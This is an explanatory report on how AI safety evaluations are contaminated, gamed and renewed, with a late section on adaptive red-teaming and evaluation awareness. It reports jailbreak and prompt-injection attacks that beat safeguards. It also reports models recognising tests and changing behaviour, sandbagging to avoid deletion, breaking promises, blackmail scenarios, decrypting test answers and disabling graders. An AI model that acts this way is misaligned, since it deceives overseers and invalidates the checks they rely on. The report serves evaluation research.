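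None of these rules helps once the developer has the questions, so the agency then has to rotate them. It can record which developers' systems have received each question and how often, and retire a question after a set number of uses or any sign of a leak. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the used one into a validation set after each round. The agency could likewise use retired questions as the practice half of a reusable holdout.

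Anchor questions, which appear in both the old and new tests, help the agency tell whether a lower score after a rotation reflects a worse model or a harder test. Suppose last year's model scored 96% overall, this year's model scores 93%, and both refuse 95% of the anchor questions. The models then seem equally safe and the new questions harder, so the agency should add about three points to the new score or lower the pass mark by three. Statisticians call this adjustment equating.

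This requires many anchors. With 200 anchors and refusal rates near 95%, the difference between two models' rates has a standard error of about two percentage points if their errors are independent. The agency could easily mistake a three-point change in the model for a change in the test.

Leaked anchors cause a worse error. A developer might log last year's test and train its new model to refuse 99% of the anchors, while the model refuses only 90% of the new questions. An agency that trusts the anchors will conclude that the model is very safe and that the new questions are nine points harder. When it equates the scores, it will adjust the 90% upwards and pass the model, so memorising a few old questions will have raised the result for the whole test.

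An agency can avoid this by using anchor models instead of anchor items. It would keep copies of several models with public weights, run them on its own computers and compare their scores on both versions. These models cannot have trained on the new questions, and running them reveals nothing to any developer. But they must be about as capable as the models under test, because a question that is hard for an old model may be easy for a new one.

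### How many new questions a test needs

Suppose 2% of dangerous requests get a harmful answer. The chance that *n* randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 149. An agency therefore needs about 150 fresh questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If only one request in a thousand gets a harmful answer, it needs about 3,000. To estimate a refusal rate near 95% to within one percentage point either way, it needs about 1,800.

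A mandate that covers 100 categories of hazard with 150 questions each requires 15,000 questions. If the agency tests 20 models a year and wants never to send the same question to two developers, it must write 300,000 questions a year. If it instead tests all 20 models on the same day, before any developer can use its logs, one set of 15,000 is enough for each round, but companies have to wait for the test date.

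Software can produce more questions by rewording existing ones, but this adds less evidence than it seems to. If an agency writes 15 questions and rewords each ten ways, a model that mishandles one wording will probably mishandle the others. The 150 items may then provide little more evidence than the original 15, and a model that fails 2% of the time would pass all 15 about three times out of four.

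### Three ways to renew a test

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of language models that draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. It replaces about a sixth of its 1,000 questions every month and holds back the new ones for a month before publishing them. It also re-runs 40 to 50 models on the new questions, and those models could serve as anchor models.

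This schedule protects against accidental contamination, because a model that finished training before a question existed cannot have trained on it. It offers little protection against a developer that deliberately trains on the test, because five sixths of the current questions are public. A model that would get 80% of unseen questions right could memorise the public ones and score about 97%. A mandated version would have to hide every question until it is retired.

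LiveBench's total score also changes meaning over time. White and colleagues prefer to replace the oldest and easiest tasks, which makes the test harder by design. It had 18 tasks in six categories in 2024, while *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) counts 21 datasets in seven. A changing test suits a ranking of current models but not a law with a fixed pass mark. A safety agency would also lack the ready supply of new questions that mathematics competitions provide, although it could adapt requests that real attackers have tried. Under China's chatbot rules, companies are also expected to keep updating their own banks of test questions.

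Cruz and Aji propose an LLM Olympiad that would use each set of questions only once. Outside experts would submit tasks, but could not enter a model in the same round. The organisers would encrypt the exam and publish a hash of the encrypted file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They would then run all the frozen models with the same software. Once the exam was public, outsiders could check that nobody had changed it, and developers could see which questions their models got wrong.

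An agency would have to write a complete new test for every round, and a company that failed would have to wait for the next round. Cruz and Aji warn that a small exam may favour models that happen to suit the chosen tasks. They also consider results less trustworthy when developers run the models on their own servers, because the model behind an API could change without notice. The organisers could repeat some questions to check for inconsistent answers, but this would not reveal every change. Nobody has yet tried the full procedure.

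In Education Next's *Why Not Have Open Tests?*, the economist Eric Hanushek proposes making every test question public. He imagines a bank of 1,500 questions that covers all of fourth-grade mathematics, so teachers could teach to the test and still teach the whole curriculum. A computer would give each child a random selection and adjust the difficulty to the child's answers. Hanushek compares this to the written exam for American private pilots, where learning the concepts is easier than memorising the published answers. He also expects public comments to improve the questions, and he argues that one permanent bank is cheaper than constantly writing new questions.

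The argument depends on memorisation being harder than understanding. Developers can easily train a language model on 1,500 questions, so the bank would have to be much larger, or software would have to generate new questions from published rules. The questions would also have to cover what users ask. This may be possible for ordinary requests, and a model that learnt the whole bank would then be a safer product. However, attackers can look for requests the bank leaves out.

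| Method | Items public during testing | New items a year for a 1,000-item test | Comparing scores over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench's monthly refresh | Five sixths | About 2,000 | Re-run older models on new items |
| Sealed exam once a year | None | 1,000 | Re-run older models on the new exam |
| Open bank | All | Few, after a much larger first bank | Easy while the bank stays the same |

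### A simulated market with private tests

New hidden questions can also measure something slightly different from what the test's public description says. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores the consequences in a simulated market. Language models play six AI developers, a regulator and several types of investor, while fixed rules govern the media and 51 groups of consumers. Each run covers 40 months. The simulated AI products vary in six skills, such as reasoning, coding and safety. The 13 benchmarks weight these skills differently, as do the consumer groups. The researchers measure the gap between a product's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match that benchmark.

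The simulations compare five arrangements of 13 benchmarks. In the first, all are public. In the second, all are private. The third has eight public, three partly private and two private benchmarks, and in the fourth, all are partly private. In the second, third and fourth, the hidden items weight the skills somewhat differently from the public description, and private results appear only every three months. The fifth is a control that keeps the delayed reporting but weights the skills the same way in the hidden and public items.

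When all the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten of them and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gaps on those three widened in all ten runs that used language models as the decision-makers. In the control runs with language models, each benchmark's gap widened 40% to 70% of the time, about the 50% expected by chance.

The clinical benchmark mainly rewards medical knowledge, but the simulated developers had invested more in reasoning because the 13 benchmarks together reward it more. The hidden version moved some weight from knowledge to reasoning, so scores rose even though the products were no more useful to doctors. On most other benchmarks, the hidden version moved weight away from the developers' strongest skills, so inflated scores fell and came closer to matching consumers' satisfaction.

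The simulation is poor evidence about whether secrecy makes developers behave better. In runs where fixed rules replaced the language models, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same products with different weights, and hardly any from changes in what developers built. Dave and colleagues chose the weights by hand. In the rule-based runs, adding a benchmark for expert knowledge at the start stopped the clinical and legal gaps from widening. They also modelled a market driven by rankings, where a low score loses a developer customers but never keeps its product off sale.

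The result is still a useful warning about writing replacement questions. An agency that says it tests medical knowledge should check that its hidden items do so. It could run several models with public weights on both the hidden items and a published sample, and compare the results skill by skill. If models that are good at reasoning but poor at medicine do much better on the hidden items than on the published ones, the agency should rewrite the hidden items before using them to decide which products may be sold.

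## Experiments comparing published test items with unseen ones

Researchers can test directly whether publication inflates scores by writing new test items that closely match the published ones and running the same AI models on both sets. If a model gets 92% of the published questions right and 84% of the new ones, the estimated inflation is eight points. Studies using photographs, school mathematics and popular misconceptions have found gaps from almost nothing to 16 points, though one of the largest came mostly from the new items being harder. There is less evidence on safety tests, and much of it concerns training for a type of task rather than leaked items.

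### What has to match

A gap between scores on published and unseen questions can come from inflation, harder new questions or chance. Suppose the chemistry agency publishes its 300 dangerous questions and writes 300 new ones two years later. A new model refuses 96% of the published questions and 88% of the new ones. To check whether the new questions are harder, the agency runs a model whose training ended before publication. It refuses 80% of the published questions and 77% of the new ones. That model cannot have learnt the published questions, so the new ones seem to be three points harder, which leaves five points of inflation. But with only 300 questions in each set, the older model's three-point drop has a standard error of more than three points, so the agency would need a much larger test to be sure.

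Published and unseen items must also share the same format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recast two tests as multiple choice, newer models gained a lead over older ones that was absent in the original format. A change of format can therefore create or hide a gap in scores even if the subject matter stays the same.

Safety tests are especially sensitive to scoring, because a judge has to decide whether each response is harmful. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected responses from 13 models to the prompts of five published safety tests and scored every response under all five tests' rules. The table shows the results for the prompts of one test, ForbiddenQuestions.

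| Scoring rule | What counts as unsafe | Responses rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial help with a request that breaks policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The responses were identical throughout. Across all the combinations, changing the scoring rule changed a model's score more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, against 9.9), although Khan and Hadfield-Menell consider this comparison only suggestive. An agency that replaces its questions and its judge in the same year will not know which of the two changed the scores.

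### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Developers of image-recognition programs spent almost a decade competing on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and on a smaller collection called CIFAR-10, repeatedly tuning their programs on the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check whether this had inflated the scores. They collected 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the original sources and labelling instructions.

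Every program did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Tuning is an unlikely cause, because the ranking hardly changed and the best programs tended to lose the least. On CIFAR-10, the leading program lost 2.9 points, while one that started at 85.6% lost 12.5. If tuning were the cause, the newest programs should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of it. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have inflated all the scores by a similar amount.

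Recht and colleagues' preferred explanation for the lower scores is that the new images were harder. Online workers had helped select the photographs for ImageNet by marking those that showed the object named in the label, and they did not always agree. The researchers made three versions of the new test, all with correct labels. The average score was 2 points higher than on the original test for the version with the highest agreement between workers, and 12 points lower for the version that matched ImageNet's agreement rates.

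Even that careful matching left the new test harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers had judged each new photograph, so some difficult photographs got high agreement by luck and entered the test. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias reduced the drop in scores from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

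A safety agency could make the same mistake if it used a small pilot to choose replacement questions. It should measure the difficulty of the chosen questions again, with fresh data, before using them. The ranking of programs hardly changed between the original ImageNet test and the new one, but with a pass mark of 80%, the best program would have passed the original with 82.9% and no program would have passed the new one.

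Harder items may also lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. In the chemistry example, the older model's three-point drop may therefore overstate how much the harder questions lowered the new model's score, in which case the true inflation would be more than five points.

### Matched questions for language models

With language models, contamination is an additional risk. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for it using GSM8k, a public test of school mathematics. They hired people to write new problems with the same number of steps as the old ones, and a second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the checks. The researchers then dropped 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, and called the resulting set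 GSM1k.

People trying to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other people, given 15 minutes, solved slightly more new problems than GSM8k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Newer models' scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation, but the relationship was only moderate (r² = 0.36).

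Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen the answers than that the company took special care with the training data of that model alone. If they are right, publishing a capability test does little harm once the best models find it easy. Even the weaker models did more than recite answers, since Phi-2 lost 6% on the new problems but still solved over half of them.

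Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, found larger gaps on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. They chose it partly because it bears on safety, and wrote new questions by hand to match part of its section on misconceptions. The new set had to pass four checks. Models that predate TruthfulQA had to do equally well on both sets, and the sets had to be similar in meaning by a numerical measure. In the other two checks, neither a trained classifier nor human readers could tell the sets apart better than by guessing.

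Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the published questions than on the unseen ones. Strong models were also affected in this experiment, with gaps of 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4. However, the checks that the two sets were equally difficult could have missed a real difference. For one older model, the margin of error in that comparison was eight points, half the largest gap.

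Haimes and colleagues could not rebuild all of TruthfulQA because its writers had discarded many questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. An agency that selects questions this way should keep a copy of the model it used. It should also expect a bias. Wohnig and colleagues point out that a test made only of questions that certain models fail will make any other model look better by comparison.

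Researchers can also look for memorisation without measuring a gap in scores. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to reword two mathematics tests and measured how well 31 models predicted the original and reworded text. A model that predicts the original much better has probably seen it. About half of the models seemed to have trained on the tests' practice problems, which developers can legitimately use.

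The evidence about the test problems themselves was weaker. The model Qwen-1.8B correctly continued the text at every sampled point in 25 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test. Trask and colleagues cite the survey as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of the models, but leaked practice problems are a poor reason to hide test problems. The method also does not detect leakage in models trained on practice and test problems equally often.

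### Adding a test to the training data on purpose

None of these comparisons shows how much a given amount of contamination raises a score, because outsiders cannot see what the models trained on. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, controlled the amount of contamination by training their own small models, with 34 million to 344 million weights. They mixed as many as 3,162 copies of the MATH test, including its solutions, into the training text.

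With ten or fewer copies of the test problems in the training text, scores stayed close to those of clean models. At around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, so the gains came entirely from memorisation.

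Contamination affected the models' predictions well before it raised their scores. With a single copy of the test in their training data, almost all the models predicted the reference solutions better than a clean model could with unlimited computing, if the researchers' fitted curve holds at every scale. An examiner with access to the weights might therefore detect contamination too slight to help a model pass.

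Longer training on fresh text diluted the contamination and weakened the models' memory of the test solutions. Training on MATH's separate practice problems also made models forget the solutions if they had seen more than ten copies of them, so these models got worse at predicting them. Models that had seen fewer copies improved. A drop in score after training on separate practice problems can therefore be a sign that a model had been relying on memorised solutions.

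Making the models' output more random also reduced the inflation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

Longer solutions are harder to recite because the model has more chances to go wrong. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, the model's error falls as the solution goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the error at token *t* (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token) is roughly *E* + *At*^(−*α*), where *E* is the part that never goes away and *α* determines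 how fast the rest shrinks.

If *E* is above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If *E* is close to zero, that chance depends on *α*. With *E* at 0 and *A* at 0.1, a model with an *α* of 0.5 completes a memorised 400-token solution about 2% of the time, while one with an *α* of 2 does so about 90% of the time. When *α* is above 1, the model's confidence rises so quickly that length has little effect. Raising the temperature exposes memorisation because it lowers *α*.

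These results come from one mathematics test and from models far smaller than today's leading ones. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 100 accidental copies of MATH would make up only about one part in 70,000. But a developer that deliberately trains on a test in the last stage can make the test's share of the data as large as it likes.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and writes a fix, and automatic tests that it cannot see check whether the fix works. Engineers screened the tasks in 2024, with three reviewing each one. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose by only six points, to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

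The company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some automatic tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, such as one that required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never gave. Others checked for features that the description left out. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the set, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%.

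Models that had seen the answers had an advantage on these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out, and correctly identified which version of the software it belonged to. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and Google's model reproduced one fix and one description when given only the task's identification number.

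Publishing the tasks helped cause the contamination, and it can let a model with web access look up answers during the test. But it also let outsiders check the tasks. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator that has reviewed the tasks itself, labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. If a government had kept the tasks secret, a developer whose correct fix failed would have had little chance of proving it, and the faults might have lasted much longer.

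Secrecy would not have prevented all the contamination either, because the fixes were in public code before anyone made them into a test. An agency that builds a hidden test from public material may find that models already know the answers. OpenAI recommended moving to the public part of another coding test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It also called for more tests that experts write privately from scratch, although these cost more.

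### How far this applies to safety tests

Most of these experiments use mathematics, code or photographs, where each item has its own right answer. In a refusal test, the right response to every dangerous question is much the same and can be one short sentence, so sampling at a higher temperature would probably do little to expose memorised refusals. Developers can also train a model for the type of task, so they have less need to make it memorise individual items.

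*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic. The test puts a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also gave ethical reasons reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. However, training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

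The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This improved the test score just as much with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in an audit. With the first kind of training, the developer had produced an excellent score using scenarios that only resembled the test, so hiding the test items would not have prevented the problem.

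Accidental overlap occurs in safety data too. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a refusal-training set, built partly from public sources, that contained 37 of the 440 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public refusal test. The researchers excluded those prompts from their evaluation. On a different test, the model refused 59% of unsafe requests before the training and only 17% after it, so the training did not carry over. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that ten safety filters did 6.5 to 57.2 points worse on new prompts than on published ones. The new prompts also differed in style, so the gaps do not measure score inflation alone.

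Developers have an incentive to score low on dangerous-capability tests, because a high score counts against them. Accidental contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but a developer that obtained the items could train its model to fail them. A sign of this would be a lower score on the leaked items than on new ones. Coding tests can also measure dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes software engineering as a key part of the company's "Medium" risk level for models that act autonomously. Memorised fixes would have exaggerated that risk, and the benchmark's faulty automatic tests would have hidden some of it.

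An agency can avoid most of the matching problems if it splits one pool of questions at random, as in the reusable holdout. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety test from the consortium MLCommons that is split this way into 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones, so the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance. If a model gives unsafe responses to 5% of prompts, the difference between its two results has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A model that does one point better on the practice set has therefore very probably trained on it. But a model that has only learnt to handle this style of prompt would do equally well on both sets, so the agency would also need prompts in other styles.

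## Experiments with adaptive red-teaming and with models that recognise tests

Red-teamers can supply those other styles because they change their approach after every refusal. In experiments from 2025, adaptive attackers got past most safeguards more than 90% of the time, although fixed lists of attacks had hardly ever worked on the same safeguards. Adaptive red-teaming is hard to train for, but the result depends on who does it and for how long. As with hidden test sets, a model can also recognise an unfamiliar question as part of a test and behave differently. Some models also cheat during tests by looking up answers or exploiting the scoring program. Keeping the questions secret makes the answers harder to look up but doesn't protect the scoring program.

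### How an adaptive test runs

In the chemistry mandate, the testers' goal could be to get a usable recipe for any gas on a list. The agency would give them a budget, such as 40 hours and 2,000 messages, and decide what feedback they receive. They might see only the chatbot's replies, or also the confidence score of the filter that screens those replies. A stopping rule could end the test at the first usable recipe, which would measure how long the testers take to get one. Letting them use their whole budget would instead show how many separate weaknesses they can find. Two chemists might have to agree that a recipe would work before it counts.

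*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the testers' work as a loop. The attacker, who can be a person or a program, proposes requests, scores the responses and uses the most promising requests to plan the next round. The researchers checked every successful attack themselves, because an attack can fool an automatic judge as well as the model.

### The same safeguards under fixed and adaptive attacks

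Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent safeguards for language models. Some protect against jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers out of a model. Others protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's interests. Most of the papers that introduced these safeguards had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The table shows results for three of them on AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection.

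| Safeguard | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

The other safeguards did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters that screen text for attacks, and 71% of the time against a fourth. They succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which, like MetaSecAlign, rely on training models on examples of attacks. The results for these three safeguards are direct evidence about teaching to the test. Training on known attacks gave MetaSecAlign an excellent score on a fixed test but almost no protection from an attacker who adapted.

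These rates apply to determined attackers. For each safeguard, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and assumed the attacker had a lot of computing power. They warn against using the rates to rank the safeguards. They still consider filters useful against casual misuse. Most of the safeguards came from research papers, so a current commercial chatbot with several layers of protection may resist attacks for longer.

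### What a pass means

The tester's skill matters a great deal. On a selected set of safeguards and tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers succeeded every time. An agency that relied on the search alone would have missed the failures in the other 31%. But the human result counts a success by any of more than 500 participants in an online competition, so it is weak evidence of what a team of five could find in a week.

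Suppose a chatbot has a weakness that a good team takes 100 hours on average to find, with the same chance of success in every hour. A team with 40 hours will miss it 67% of the time. If two such teams test the chatbot separately, there is a 44% chance that only one finds the weakness. They would then disagree about whether the chatbot is safe, although neither had made a mistake. A team would need 300 hours to have a 95% chance of finding the weakness.

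"No failure found" therefore means little without a record of how much effort went into the search. If an expert team finds no failure in 40 hours, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only weaknesses that such a team would find in less than about 13 hours on average. Many more people will attack the chatbot after release. If 1,000 customers each spend an hour on it, and each is a tenth as productive as the expert team, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds a weakness that would take the team 100 hours on average. Real attackers learn as they go, so their chance of success in each hour probably rises over time.

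Nasr and colleagues similarly conclude that a failed attack cannot prove that a safeguard is robust, so an evaluator can only try as hard as possible to break it and report that the attempt failed. A law that requires such testing has to define when the evaluator can stop.

### Standardising effort instead of items

An agency cannot put the same questions to every model in an adaptive test, but it can make the same effort each time by fixing the hours, the number of messages and the computing budget. It should also fix what the testers know, because this can affect the results substantially. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every safeguard. Their automated attack on a safeguard called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the safeguard and 95% with it.

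Skill is harder to equalise than hours. An agency could keep several models with public weights and known weaknesses, and time how long each team takes to break them. If one team needs 10 hours on average and another needs 20, then 150 hours of the faster team's work equal about 300 of the slower team's. The legal standard could be that testers find no usable recipe within 300 hours at the slower team's pace. Testing 20 models a year to this standard would take the slower team 6,000 hours, about a year's work for four full-time testers. The conversion is rough, because a team good at breaking one model may be poor at breaking another.

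The agency could also use two teams and fail the model if either one produces a usable recipe. This settles most disagreements, since a working recipe proves the weakness exists, whichever team finds it. It also makes the test stricter, because two teams with 40 hours each would miss the 100-hour weakness 45% of the time, compared with 67% for one team.

Automated attacks are cheaper than people and easier to repeat, but a developer can train against a fixed attack program just as it can train on fixed questions. Nasr and colleagues note that developers of image recognition programs made them more robust by training them against an adapting attacker, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. They say that developers should not treat automated attacks as a target. An agency could first run a standard program, so that results can be compared, and then have people continue with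 their own methods.

Reports should state the conditions of the test as well as its result. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations distinguishes between claims that a model has a capability, claims that a safeguard withstands attack, and comparisons of models under equivalent conditions. Even a fixed test can be run under different conditions without anyone noticing. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the agency had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had posted.

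### How well models recognise tests

Fixed and adaptive tests both rely on the model behaving in the test as it does in use. Hiding the test items does not guarantee this, because a question the model has never seen can still look like a test. For example, the company in the scenario might have only three employees and a database that returns the same record every time. A model with evaluation awareness may notice such signs.

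Needham and colleagues (2025), whose experiment The Decoder reported, asked language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The researchers recommended that evaluators measure evaluation awareness separately.

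Later models seem to recognise tests at least as well, and some seldom mention it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An examiner who searched the model's output for remarks about being in a test would have missed nearly all the cases.

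Other models now mention more often that they may be in a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, the head of the testing company Apollo Research, describes a rise from about 2% to 20.6%. Chinese models were slower to develop the ability to recognise tests but caught up within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). While working through one scenario, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional. These rates come from different models and tests, so they show a direction but do not measure a common trend.

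### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it always does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models acted in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which the model came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas a model trying to look safe would do better in the tests.

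Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the model. Telling it only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured shifted the results a long way, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The models whose results differed most between tests and real use also most often misstated the test's purpose. A model that is safe in use could therefore fail a mandated test just because it misunderstood what the examiner wanted.

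*当AI学会"看人下菜碟"* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI that gave a similar result for beliefs about scoring. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite contents. In one set, the company's leaders valued honesty but the scoring program rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. In the other, the leaders wanted the task finished but the program rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, in a task that it could complete only by editing it. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when trained on the documents in which the program rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when trained on those in which it rewarded honesty.

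A third result comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, but the added sentence also revealed that the test measured behaviour, which fits their finding that the supposed purpose matters most. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one sentence in one task.

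Models can also hide their capabilities. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers but then submitted a failing score. That behaviour would help a model pass a test for dangerous capabilities.

These experiments suggest a problem with Truong and colleagues' proposal to keep a test's content private but publish its design. The published design would probably end up in the training data of later models. Even if every question were new, a model that had learnt what the agency measures and what it counts as a good result would have the information that changed behaviour in all three experiments.

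### Making a test look like real use

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* describes three remedies: evaluators can make test environments resemble real use, developers can keep information about evaluations out of the training data, and either can try to suppress the model's awareness during the test. The last two require a developer's help or access to the model's internals, but an agency can work on making tests realistic without either.

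AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of press coverage from December, advises test builders to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's own account, *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company supplements fixed tests by monitoring its models during training and use, simulating deployment, and having auditors actively look for misbehaviour.

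An agency can also take its items from real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) propose public chat data as a source that outsiders can use, because hand-written prompts can be unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. This works best for common behaviour. If users ask how to make a toxic gas in one conversation in 100,000, an agency would need 30 million conversations to collect 300 such requests. Public chats may also be in the training data already, and people who agree to share their conversations may ask different things from people who do not.

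The randomised audit through ordinary customer accounts goes further because it uses the real product with its real settings. The questions can still reveal the audit if they arrive in a burst or are unusually well written. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one reason why testing only the finished model is not enough. It recommends placing outside evaluators inside the company, with the same access as employees, so they can observe a model earlier and in ordinary work.

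An agency can check how far recognition affects its own test by repeating peralice's comparison. It would add a sentence about the test to a random half of the prompts. If the refusal rate changes, the model's beliefs about the test affect the result. If the rate stays the same, being tested may not change the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised the test in both halves. Fable 5.1's small change from 57% to 53% fits either explanation.

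### Models that cheat during tests

Recognising a test can also help a model find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. In some cases, the model worked out which test it was taking, then obtained and decrypted the answers.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, used language models to search the agency's past test records for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, which makes the measurement invalid. They separate solution contamination, in which a model obtains information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. The table shows the share of test records in which a model succeeded by cheating.

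| Test | What the models did | Type of cheating | Share of records (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Disabled checks in the code | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
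| CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench (hacking) | Crashed the server instead of using the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

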